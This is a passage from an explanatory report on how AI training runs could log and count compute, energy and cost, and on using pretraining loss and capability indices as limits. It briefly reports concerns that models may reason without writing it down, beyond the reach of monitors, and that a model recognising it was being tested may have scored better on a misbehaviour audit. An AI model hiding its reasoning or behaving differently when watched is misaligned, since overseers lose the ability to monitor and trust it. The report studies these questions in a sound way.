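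The estimates get much worse when CodeCarbon can't read the processor's energy counters, which is normal in containers and virtual machines. It then estimates energy use from the processor's load and rated power. On the machines its developers tested, this gave results between 60% too low and 190% too high, according to CodeCarbon's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If NVML is missing, CodeCarbon leaves out the GPUs. The saved results don't show whether the carbon figure came from live local data or from a world average.

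A better source is the management controller in most servers, which measures the power of the whole machine. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) subtracts the readings from the chips and processors from the controller's total and attributes the remainder to fans, power conversion and other parts. The controller's figures for the processors agreed with the processors' own counters to within 0.6%. Controllers sometimes give only one reading every five minutes, but that is enough for the steady load of pretraining.

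If the chips in the example run averaged 600 watts, they would use about 490 megawatt-hours. If the run used 128 servers and each drew another 800 watts outside its chips, processors and memory, a tool that read only those components would miss about 80 megawatt-hours.

An energy measurement cannot replace an operation count, because power draw is not proportional to utilisation. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, an A100 drew 307 watts at 28% utilisation and 189 watts at 0.4%.

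### A minimal standard log

All these tools are in use, but no widely used format combines their output into one record of a run. The design below is a proposal, though parts of it have been implemented before.

The closest is MLPerf Training, a benchmark in which companies compete to train a given model to a set quality in the shortest time. Its rules require the software to print one line for each important event, such as the start of the run or an accuracy result. Each line has a fixed marker, a time in milliseconds, a standard name for the event, and a value. A program checks that the required lines are present and valid, and the organisers publish the logs with the results. The format covers timing and quality but not total FLOP. It also offers little help with recording weeks of restarts, because most MLPerf runs are far shorter than a large pretraining run.

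The Allen Institute for AI set a precedent for long runs by publishing Weights & Biases logs for its Olmo models, including Olmo 3. The institute also releases its code and data, so the logs contain little that it would need to keep private. Other groups would need a way to publish a summary without the full logs.

A minimal log could consist of these events:

| Event | When | What to record |
|---|---|---|
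| Run start | Once | Run identifier, total and active parameters |
| Segment start | Every launch or restart | Run identifier, checkpoint loaded, cluster, type and number of chips |
| Settings | At each segment start and after any change | Batch size, context length, number formats, FLOP per step |
| Training progress | Every 100 steps | Step, tokens processed, loss; in reinforcement learning, separate tokens for generation and learning |
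| Chip readings | Every 30 seconds | Tensor-core activity, clock speed, energy counter |
| Server power | Every 5 minutes | Power of the whole machine |
| Evaluation | Every test | Name of the test, score, step |
| Segment end | Every stop | Last step, reason for stopping |

The amount of data is manageable. For the example run, recording one quantity every 30 seconds from each of 1,024 chips produces about 97 million values, which take up less than a gigabyte.

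**Joining restarts.** Pedersen and colleagues followed one pretraining run on 6,144 chips that was split into at least 174 jobs. To join such jobs, the software can store the run identifier in every checkpoint, the saved copy of the model from which training resumes. Each new segment then inherits the identifier automatically. If a crash prevents the software from recording the end of a segment, the last progress line has to be used as the end.

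Steps that were repeated appear twice in the log. If the example run crashed at step 400,000 and resumed from a checkpoint at step 399,000, the log would contain 751,000 steps, of which 750,000 contributed to the final model. The extra 1,000 steps would have taken about an hour and 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The log should keep both totals so the group can apply whichever counting rule it needs.

CodeCarbon's documentation warns that hardware energy counters can wrap round to zero when they reach their maximum, or restart if the driver reloads. To calculate a run's total energy, the software should therefore add up the differences between successive readings, discarding any negative ones, instead of subtracting the first reading from the last.

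When a run spans several clusters, each cluster should log only the tokens its own chips processed, so that no token is counted twice when the totals are added. A simple average of the clusters' utilisation would give a small, efficient cluster too much weight, so the summary should instead divide the total FLOP performed by the total that all the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time.

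**Exporting a summary.** A program can reduce the log to totals for each segment and leave out code versions, file names, data sources and training settings that the group wants to keep private. The summary should state which operations the counter skipped, what share of chip-hours the telemetry covered, and which energy figures are estimates. The program should also compare the counted FLOP with 6ND and with the chip readings, and flag any large gap that recomputation doesn't explain. That comparison would have exposed the threefold error in Megatron-LM. The group can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. An auditor who later gets access to the log can use the hash to check whether it is the one the group summarized.

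## Deciding which work to count

Even with a complete log of every operation, someone has to decide which operations to count. Much of a project's computation never goes directly into the final model. Chips recalculate results to save memory, researchers abandon unsuccessful versions, and other models generate some of the training data. Whether to count this work depends on the purpose of the total, so two honest totals for the same project can easily differ by half. A monitor who wants to predict a model's abilities needs to count the work that shaped it, while one who wants to estimate what it would take to build a similar model from scratch also needs to count the failed attempts.

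### Three sets of rules

The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends counting the work that shaped the final model. It excludes recomputation, which only saves memory. It also excludes discarded branches, the versions a developer trains and then abandons, because the final model does not explicitly include anything from them.

Casper and colleagues consider these exclusions loopholes, because developers facing a legal threshold could move work into an excluded category. Under their seven principles, developers would have to count everything they spend on developing a model, except for open resources and work that only reduces risks to society. Developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to submit itemised reports. Regulators would set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update them regularly.

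The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to count compute. For most models, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to changes in the parameters. To find out whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, they use a cumulative count of all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate some synthetic data (training data produced by a model). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

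| | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Exclude | Count | Exclude |
| Discarded branches | Exclude | Count | Exclude if only people learned from them |
| Synthetic data | Not covered | Count | Count in the cumulative total unless public |
| Teacher models | Not covered | Count | Exclude the teacher's training |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named | Not named, but "all" compute counts | Not named, but parameter updates count |
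| Safety work | Not covered | Exclude if it only reduces risk | Exclude testing, count training |
| Open resources | Not covered | Exclude | Exclude public synthetic data, count weights built into the model |
| Number precision | Count all operations equally | Not covered | Count all operations equally |
| Permitted error | Approximations that change the total by under 5% | Reasonable estimates, no fixed margin | 30% of the reported figure |

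The Forum's argument for leaving recomputation out of the count is the stronger one. A group whose chips had more memory could train an identical model without recomputing anything, so counting recomputation makes the total depend on the hardware. The exclusion also seems hard to exploit, since recalculating a known result cannot improve a model.

Casper and colleagues have a stronger case for counting discarded branches. If a developer trains eight versions and releases the best, the other seven helped it choose. Deciding which experiments belong to which model is difficult, because researchers may test a technique once and use it in five models. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear.

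**Synthetic data.** The Commission's cumulative count includes the compute used to generate rejected samples. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended leaving synthetic data out because a developer can reuse it for other models, auditors can't easily recognise it in a dataset, and a company that buys it should not be treated differently from one that generates it. The study acknowledged, however, that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

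The Commission's exemption for public data leaves a gap, because a developer could publish its synthetic data and subtract the compute. Casper and colleagues anticipated this problem for open resources and suggested that regulators could still count anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example in the previous six months.

**Teacher models.** In distillation, a model learns to imitate a stronger one, called the teacher. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher, but it appears to count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, as part of synthetic data generation, if those outputs are not public. Casper and colleagues would count both, unless the teacher is an open model from someone else.

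**Reinforcement learning.** The Commission's narrower count clearly includes the steps in which the model learns, but it may not include generating the attempts the model learns from. Erben and colleagues offer a useful test that counts any computation producing training material specific to the model's current state. They apply it to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and learning from it took 10¹¹, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

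**Safety work.** Casper and colleagues would exempt work such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, to avoid discouraging developers from making models safer. Erben and colleagues warn against such exemptions because safety techniques can also make a model more capable. The amounts are often too small to matter either way. For Tülu 405B, a stage of training on human-style preferences took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model, so a developer would be unlikely to skip such a stage to lower its total.

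**Number precision.** The Forum, the Commission and Epoch AI do not distinguish between number formats. Erben and colleagues support this because, for the same number of operations, models trained in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic perform almost equally well. The formats differ much more in cost, which is one reason to report money and compute separately.

### Totals for the example run

Suppose the group behind the example run recomputed the whole forward pass throughout pretraining, which took 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP. It also used 2 × 10²³ FLOP on discarded branches and 3 × 10²³ on reinforcement learning, a much larger programme than the one considered earlier. Generating synthetic data with another organisation's open model took another 1.5 × 10²³, and the group kept the data private.

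| FLOP | Amount | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | European Commission, narrower count | European Commission, cumulative count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.15 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recomputation | 3.8 × 10²³ | No | Yes | No | No |
| Discarded branches | 2 × 10²³ | No | Yes | No | No |
| Synthetic data | 1.5 × 10²³ | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
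| **Total** | | **1.45 × 10²⁴** (1.60 × 10²⁴ with synthetic data) | **2.18 × 10²⁴** | **1.45 × 10²⁴** | **1.60 × 10²⁴** |

The table includes all reinforcement learning in the Commission's narrower count. If generation took a quarter of those operations and were excluded, the narrower count would fall to 1.38 × 10²⁴.

Every total for this model is far below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the choice of rules would not affect its status there. The choice would matter for a project six times as large, which would come to 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the Forum's rules (9.6 × 10²⁴ with synthetic data) but 1.3 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, under those of Casper and colleagues.

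Better measurement cannot remove a difference of this kind. In the table, the highest total for the example run is 50% above the lowest, more than the 30% error the Commission allows. That allowance is already generous, since a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still be within it. Erben and colleagues compared counting operations with multiplying chips by time for 23 models, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so the choice of method alone can account for the whole 30%.

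The Commission's formula for chips and time also includes "GPU utilisation" without specifying MFU or HFU, but it must mean MFU because the Commission excludes recomputation. A group that mistakenly used HFU for the example run's pretraining would still be within the tolerance, because the error would be only a quarter of the reported figure.

### The cost of DeepSeek-V3

The best-known dispute over what to count is about the dollar cost of training V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost as $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on NVIDIA H800 chips at an assumed $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the context length took 119,000 and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek stated that the dollar figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

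Casper and colleagues use V3 as their main example of a misleadingly low figure. During post-training, V3 learned from one of DeepSeek's R1 series of reasoning models, and the $5.576 million did not cover that model's training. Casper and colleagues conclude that the actual costs were "much greater", although they note that R1's developers had not reported its cost.

The figures now available for R1 weaken this argument considerably. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training R1-Zero, the first model in the series, took about 198 hours on 512 H800s. Training R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same number of chips, and creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $295,000 at $2 an hour.

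*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that DeepSeek built R1-Zero on V3's base model, so V3's cost already includes the teacher's pretraining. Including the rest of the teacher's training raises that cost by about 5%, to $5.87 million. Adding the teacher's pretraining as well would give about $11.2 million, but it would count the same pretraining twice. The $5.87 million figure is somewhat uncertain because DeepSeek did not specify which R1 model taught V3, and an earlier version could have cost more or less.

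So if V3's full cost was much greater than $6 million, the reason must be the research and experiments, for which DeepSeek gave no figure. Casper and colleagues are right that $5.576 million is not the cost of developing V3, but DeepSeek never said it was. Comparing that figure with other companies' entire development budgets was misleading.

The hours for R1 also show that outside estimates of a single item can be far off. Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took one-fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining, and Erben and colleagues gave a similar share for R1's post-training. Measured in chip-hours, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took only about 4% as much as pretraining. The share of operations was probably even lower, since chips usually do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

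### Experiments outside the final run

Ettinger and colleagues consider a single dollar figure like DeepSeek's unrepresentative, so they report how long each stage took for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. On a cluster of 1,024 H100s, the model was ready about 56 days after training began. Pretraining, including its shorter final stages, took about 47 days, and post-training took nine. At $2 an hour per chip, the 56 days would cost $2.75 million.

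The nine days of post-training involved much trial and error, partly because there is little theory for choosing settings. For the first stage, the developers tried four learning rates (which control how much each step changes the parameters) in parallel, using 256 chips for each over 36 hours. If they kept only one of the four resulting models, the other three used about 28,000 chip-hours, or 2% of the total. Repeated testing took more time, as did an unstable cluster. The developers lost at least one of the roughly five days of reinforcement learning to such problems.

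Parallel runs are sometimes merged rather than discarded. Near the end of pretraining, the developers ran two copies on 512 chips each and merged the results. Both contributed to the final weights, so the Commission's rule on merged models would include both.

The $2.75 million is also a price for the whole cluster, but the run used only half of the chips for the first 9.5 days. The price therefore includes about 117,000 chip-hours, 8% of the total, that the run did not use.

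The largest omission is the earlier research. Ettinger and colleagues developed their methods on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer before quickly applying them to the larger one, and the 56 days do not include that development work. The published accounts of Olmo 3 and V3 show that experiments took place outside the final run, but not how much compute they used. Without that figure, nobody can calculate either model's total under the rules of Casper and colleagues. A breakdown of a company's whole compute use would help, although someone would still have to divide the experiments among its models.

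### Epoch AI's critique of compute-based policy

Even a complete total of training compute may be a poor guide to what a model can do. In a 2025 article co-written with writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI argued that compute-based policies were becoming less useful because training had become more varied.

One problem is that some operations improve a model much more than others. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while o1-high scored 77%. Epoch AI estimates that o1-high's reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. That training may not explain the whole gain, because o1-high also used more compute to answer each question and Epoch AI was not certain that OpenAI had built it on GPT-4o. Still, Epoch AI expected that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have changed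 the scores very little.

Many totals also leave out work that makes a model better. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities but took only 3% as much compute to train. Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's Phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model, though Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. The Commission explicitly excludes the compute for training reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

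Tools such as web search and coding software can make a model more capable after training, and no rule for counting training compute can account for that gain.

Counting more items, as Casper and colleagues propose, would address the omissions, but the total would still give every operation equal weight, even though some improve the model more than others. The added items could even make the total a worse predictor of the model's abilities. In the example run, their rules add 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP of recomputation, which does not improve those abilities. All of reinforcement learning took fewer operations than that, but it may have improved the model more per operation than anything else.

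Epoch AI still considers compute a useful measure for governments, because developers decide roughly how much to use before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures are comparable across companies. It suggests combining compute with tests of what models can do, looking for better measures, and considering rules for applications or whole organisations. For its own estimates, it still adds pretraining and post-training compute and leaves out compute used for synthetic data, which would give 1.45 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the example run.

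### The itemised account

A research group can avoid choosing between these rules by publishing the amounts in the example run's table as separate items. A monitor can then calculate any of the totals, or give reinforcement learning more weight than pretraining. Casper and colleagues would require every developer to provide such an account, with reasons for each estimate and exemption, so that an auditor could check it.

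*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) reports on a biology research project that used AI agents and cost $7,703. Its cost appendix lists 2,020 GPU-hours at $2 each, a price it labels as an assumption, and lists charges for AI models separately. A reader who pays $3 an hour can therefore replace $4,040 with $6,060 and leave the other items unchanged. The GPU-hours cover the time the chips were in use, not the time the researchers held the machine. The appendix also describes work missing from the logs, including some early training jobs, and estimates that applying the later measured rate of use to the whole period would raise the GPU-hours by about 6%.

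The account of a training run should also give generation and learning separately for reinforcement learning, and state who produced any synthetic data and whether the data are public. It should name teacher models so that readers can avoid counting their pretraining twice. Recomputation can occur at every stage, so it should have its own line and be excluded from the others. For discarded branches, the group should state which experiments it included and from what date. If it kept no record of discarded branches, it should write "not recorded", because readers would take a zero or a missing line to mean that there were none.

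## Measuring what a run achieved

A monitor can use an itemised account to work out how much compute a run used, but not how good a model that compute produced. The two main measures of model quality are pretraining loss, which a group can calculate as soon as pretraining ends, and a capability index, which requires a finished model. OpenAI and Anthropic both published the pretraining loss of their past models in late 2026, but they disagree about how much to rely on it.

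### Loss and bits per byte

Two models' losses are comparable only if both models predicted the same text. Groups therefore test each model on the same held-out dataset, which they exclude from training. The loss, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so OpenAI calls it log-perplexity.

Even on the same text, the comparison fails if the models split it into different tokens. A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions, but each one is harder, so its loss per token is higher. Dividing by the length of the text corrects for this:

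bits per byte = loss in nats per token ÷ 0.693 ÷ average bytes per token

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts nats to bits.

Suppose the example model has a loss of 2.2 nats per token on a held-out dataset of 9 million bytes, with tokens that average 4.5 bytes. A rival has a loss of 2.0 with tokens that average 4.0 bytes. The example model is the better predictor despite its higher loss per token, because it covers the same text in fewer tokens. Its total loss is 4.4 million nats over 2 million predictions, and the rival's is 4.5 million nats over 2.25 million. In bits per byte, the example model scores 0.705 and the rival 0.721.

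The figure also measures how well a model's predictions could compress the dataset. A compression program using the example model's predictions could shrink it to about 793 kilobytes, compared with 812 for the rival. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), treats prediction and compression as equivalent and describes progress on them as the key to understanding advances in AI.

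Bits-per-byte scores aren't comparable across datasets. Code is more repetitive than prose, and a Hindi letter takes three bytes in UTF-8 while an English letter takes one, so a model can score lower on one dataset than on another without being any better at modeling that dataset.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. That code is private, so it should not appear in text the company collects from the internet. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and 0.732 for an unreleased model. Perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5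 to 2.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the released models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. According to a Swedish news article, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR also gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The earlier line is a rough summary, because most of the fall before 2026 happened in one step, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

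Forecasts depend heavily on the cause of the acceleration. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 about five months after GPT-6.2 Astra at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old rate.

One explanation is that research has become faster, perhaps because AI now does some of it. Mowshowitz takes the data as further evidence that progress is accelerating, and Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. But the curve doesn't show who or what produced the improvements, so it supports this explanation only if the other explanations are wrong.

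*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The bend in METR's plot falls at about the same time. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together and then used the larger supply of chips it had built up, loss would fall steeply without any change in the speed of research. gw treats this as the default explanation rather than a certainty, which seems right. If it is correct, the fall should slow once the backlog of improvements runs out. The unreleased model shows no sign of that yet, though a few months of data can't settle it.

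The shape of the curve could also be partly an artefact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. The new tokeniser's published vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, roughly twice as many as the old one. A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens and a higher loss per token. If OpenAI did not correct for this, and the new tokens were 5% longer on its code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.861 on the old scale. The curve would then understate progress between 2023 and 2024 and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. However, the change could not explain the fall in 2026 itself unless OpenAI changed its tokeniser again.

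Another possible artefact is that newer models do better on a test made of code because they train on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 openly available models on web text, code and miscellaneous data. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and the choice between them made little difference to Ivanov's conclusions. This makes it less likely that training on more code alone explains the better results, although the 19 models do not include OpenAI's. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small.

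Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would test gw's account fairly directly, because a monitor could separate the fall in loss due to larger runs from the fall due to better methods. A run report that gave both compute and loss would supply the data for this plot.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own curve, which Kaplan published partly to reciprocate. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, the three Sonnet models from 3.5 to 3.7 had 0.279, and Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026. Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, had 0.237, and an unreleased model from November had 0.225.

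These numbers are far lower than OpenAI's, but the difference doesn't show which company has the better models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

Anthropic's curve only partly resembles OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, then by about 0.043 a year up to the unreleased November model. Much of that acceleration disappears if one leaves out unreleased models, as METR did when it fitted OpenAI's curve. METR also finds Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly, it thinks, because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's account quite well, since one would not expect such a sharp bend from a company with no backlog.

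Kaplan's main point was about what loss leaves out. Anthropic scored OpenAI's models on its internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss, OpenAI's code | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same two scores and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1 on Epoch AI's public index. So Anthropic's choice of tests did not produce the large gap between reasoning models and their predecessors.

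### Limits based on loss

The two companies were also arguing about "common limits" that Pachocki had proposed, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

Loss is attractive for this purpose because it is a single number, it doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when stopping is still easy. Kaplan agrees that it is an excellent research tool and considers it a much better guide to capability than total training compute. But a given loss does not correspond to any known list of abilities. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing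 writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The lowest possible loss is also unknown, which Pachocki names as one of the proposal's difficulties. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly random.

Going by the table, a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. No choice of limit would fix this, because reasoning before answering does not lower a model's pretraining loss.

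Ivanov's analysis of 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 provides an estimate of how much progress would continue under a limit. Ivanov predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from the base model's loss (corrected for tokenisation) and the finished model's release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the usual pace continued without any improvement in loss. If the leading companies' models behaved similarly, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

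The estimate is an upper bound because the models in the sample come from a period with no limit on loss, and a developer that could not improve its base model would presumably spend more on reinforcement learning. Ivanov is unsure whether the result transfers to closed models. Still, halving the pace would be a large effect, and the result is reasonable evidence against the view that a limit would do nothing.

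Kaplan worries that this shift towards reinforcement learning would make models less safe. Among four Claude models that went through post-training together, an automated audit found less misbehaviour in those with stronger base models, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The evidence is thin, as Kaplan admits, because there are only four models and Fable 5.2 also scored highest for recognising that it was being tested, which could have improved its results. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects monitoring models to improve too.

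**Gaming.** A developer under a limit would want its loss to look worse than it is. Ivanov uses the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, as do Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. A subtler version would be hard to spot. If a model gave a probability of one in a billion to one token in every thousand, its average loss would rise by about 0.02, as much as OpenAI's loss fell in a typical year before 2026.

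Kaplan points out that developers could worsen a model's loss without cheating openly or making the final product worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or train partly on a different objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this costs developers almost nothing, whereas lowering a capability index would mean selling a worse product or lying about the results. Larsen and colleagues nevertheless consider loss harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number. They judge a limit on loss good but less good than other proposals, and would include it as one part of a larger scheme. Kaplan similarly proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

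A limit on loss per token would also treat companies differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. If a Claude model split OpenAI's code into 20% more tokens than an OpenAI model does, it would appear to reach a loss of 0.70 per token when its predictions were only as good as those of an OpenAI model at 0.84. Measuring loss in bits per byte solves this problem.

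Differences in training data are harder to correct. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes performed alike on downstream tasks when their pretraining loss was the same, but those models shared their data, tokeniser and architecture. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They could not use loss, because a model is best at predicting text like its training data. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead and found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. Their runs were tiny, at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. But if data matters anywhere near as much in large runs, much of the progress comes from changes in data, which also make losses hard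 to compare.

Ivanov's results suggest that testing on many kinds of text helps, although individual datasets agreed less well than the mixtures did. For now, loss is most reliable for tracking one developer's models over time, and Mowshowitz recommends starting with that use.

### How a capability index works

Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and hardly any model has taken all of them, so a simple average of scores would be meaningless. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method, borrows a technique from school examinations called item response theory. It assumes that each model has one capability, C, and each benchmark one difficulty, D, and that

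expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D))),

where s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Software then finds the values of C, D and s that best match all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests, as the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains.

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an s of 0.1, a model at 127 would score 21% and one at 149 would score 71%, so the benchmark separates them well. If the difficulty were 90, they would score 98% and nearly 100%. An index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests.

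Benchmarks that are still difficult for the strongest models are running short. Epoch AI's 90% interval is about 3 points wide for o3 and 7 points wide for Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model released seven months later, probably in part because fewer benchmarks were still difficult for Gemini 3 Pro. Errors in the tests are also a problem. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a once-popular test of knowledge, contain mistakes, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so a perfect model would score about 93%. The formula sets the maximum score at 100%, so it would count the points lost to these mistakes as difficulty.

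An index also depends on who chooses the benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, but most of the benchmarks are internal, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configurations, which favours Claude by an unknown amount.

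The largest gap concerns test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for the best reasoning models. The index for OpenAI's models therefore accelerated in 2024, when their loss was flat. In 2026 the trend in OpenAI's loss changed slope, but the trends in Epoch AI's index and METR's own index did not. In a research note that Techkoll summarises, METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, and that OpenAI's gains have come sometimes from this skill and sometimes from better base models. Neither index limits how much a model writes, so both combine the two effects. METR presents this explanation only as a possibility, but it fits the figures for GPT-4o and o3.

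A faster rise in an index is not direct evidence that research has sped up. nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had in 2024. Many people attributed Anthropic's speedup to AI systems that help write code, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier.

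### What a shared protocol has to fix

Losses from different developers' models are comparable only if they are measured on the same dataset, and someone has to keep that dataset private. OpenAI can't give competitors its codebase to use as a test set, and any test text that is published will soon end up in training data. An independent body could hold the text, but it would have to send it to each developer or get access to each developer's unreleased models. Evaluators who work inside the companies could run the test without giving the text to the developers or the models to the independent body. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to accepting such evaluators. The dataset should be large enough to give a small margin of error, which the evaluators should publish.

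They also have to check for contamination, meaning test text that has leaked into the training data. Ivanov used only text written after every model's training data ended. This works until new models train on more recent text, which may include the test. The dataset's keeper would need to replace it periodically and run several older models on both versions, so that results from the two can be compared. Developers would have to keep those models. For a test made of code, the keeper should also record how much of it AI wrote, since models may predict their predecessors' output unusually well.

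Small choices about text can change the result. If one group indents code with four spaces and another with a single tab, the first group's text has more bytes that are very easy to predict, so its bits per byte will be lower. The protocol should supply one exact file and its byte count. It should also fix how much preceding text the model receives, because a longer context makes the next token easier to predict.

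Loss should be measured on the base model at the end of pretraining, after the learning rate has finished falling and before any reinforcement learning. The end of pretraining needs a written definition, since developers could otherwise move ordinary next-token training into a later stage to keep the reported loss high. An index should be measured on the finished model, with a record of the tools it could use.

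Finally, an index score needs a limit on test-time compute, such as a maximum number of output tokens per task, that is the same for every company's models. Scores at two or three limits would be better. If the example model gained 2 points from a limit ten times higher and a rival gained 15, a monitor would know that the rival's advantage depended on how much its users would spend on each answer.

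## Writing the report

A research group that has logged its run, itemised its compute and tested the model can usually fit the results on two pages. The run report described here is a proposal that combines fields from existing templates with a few new ones. No conference, regulator or standards body has adopted it.

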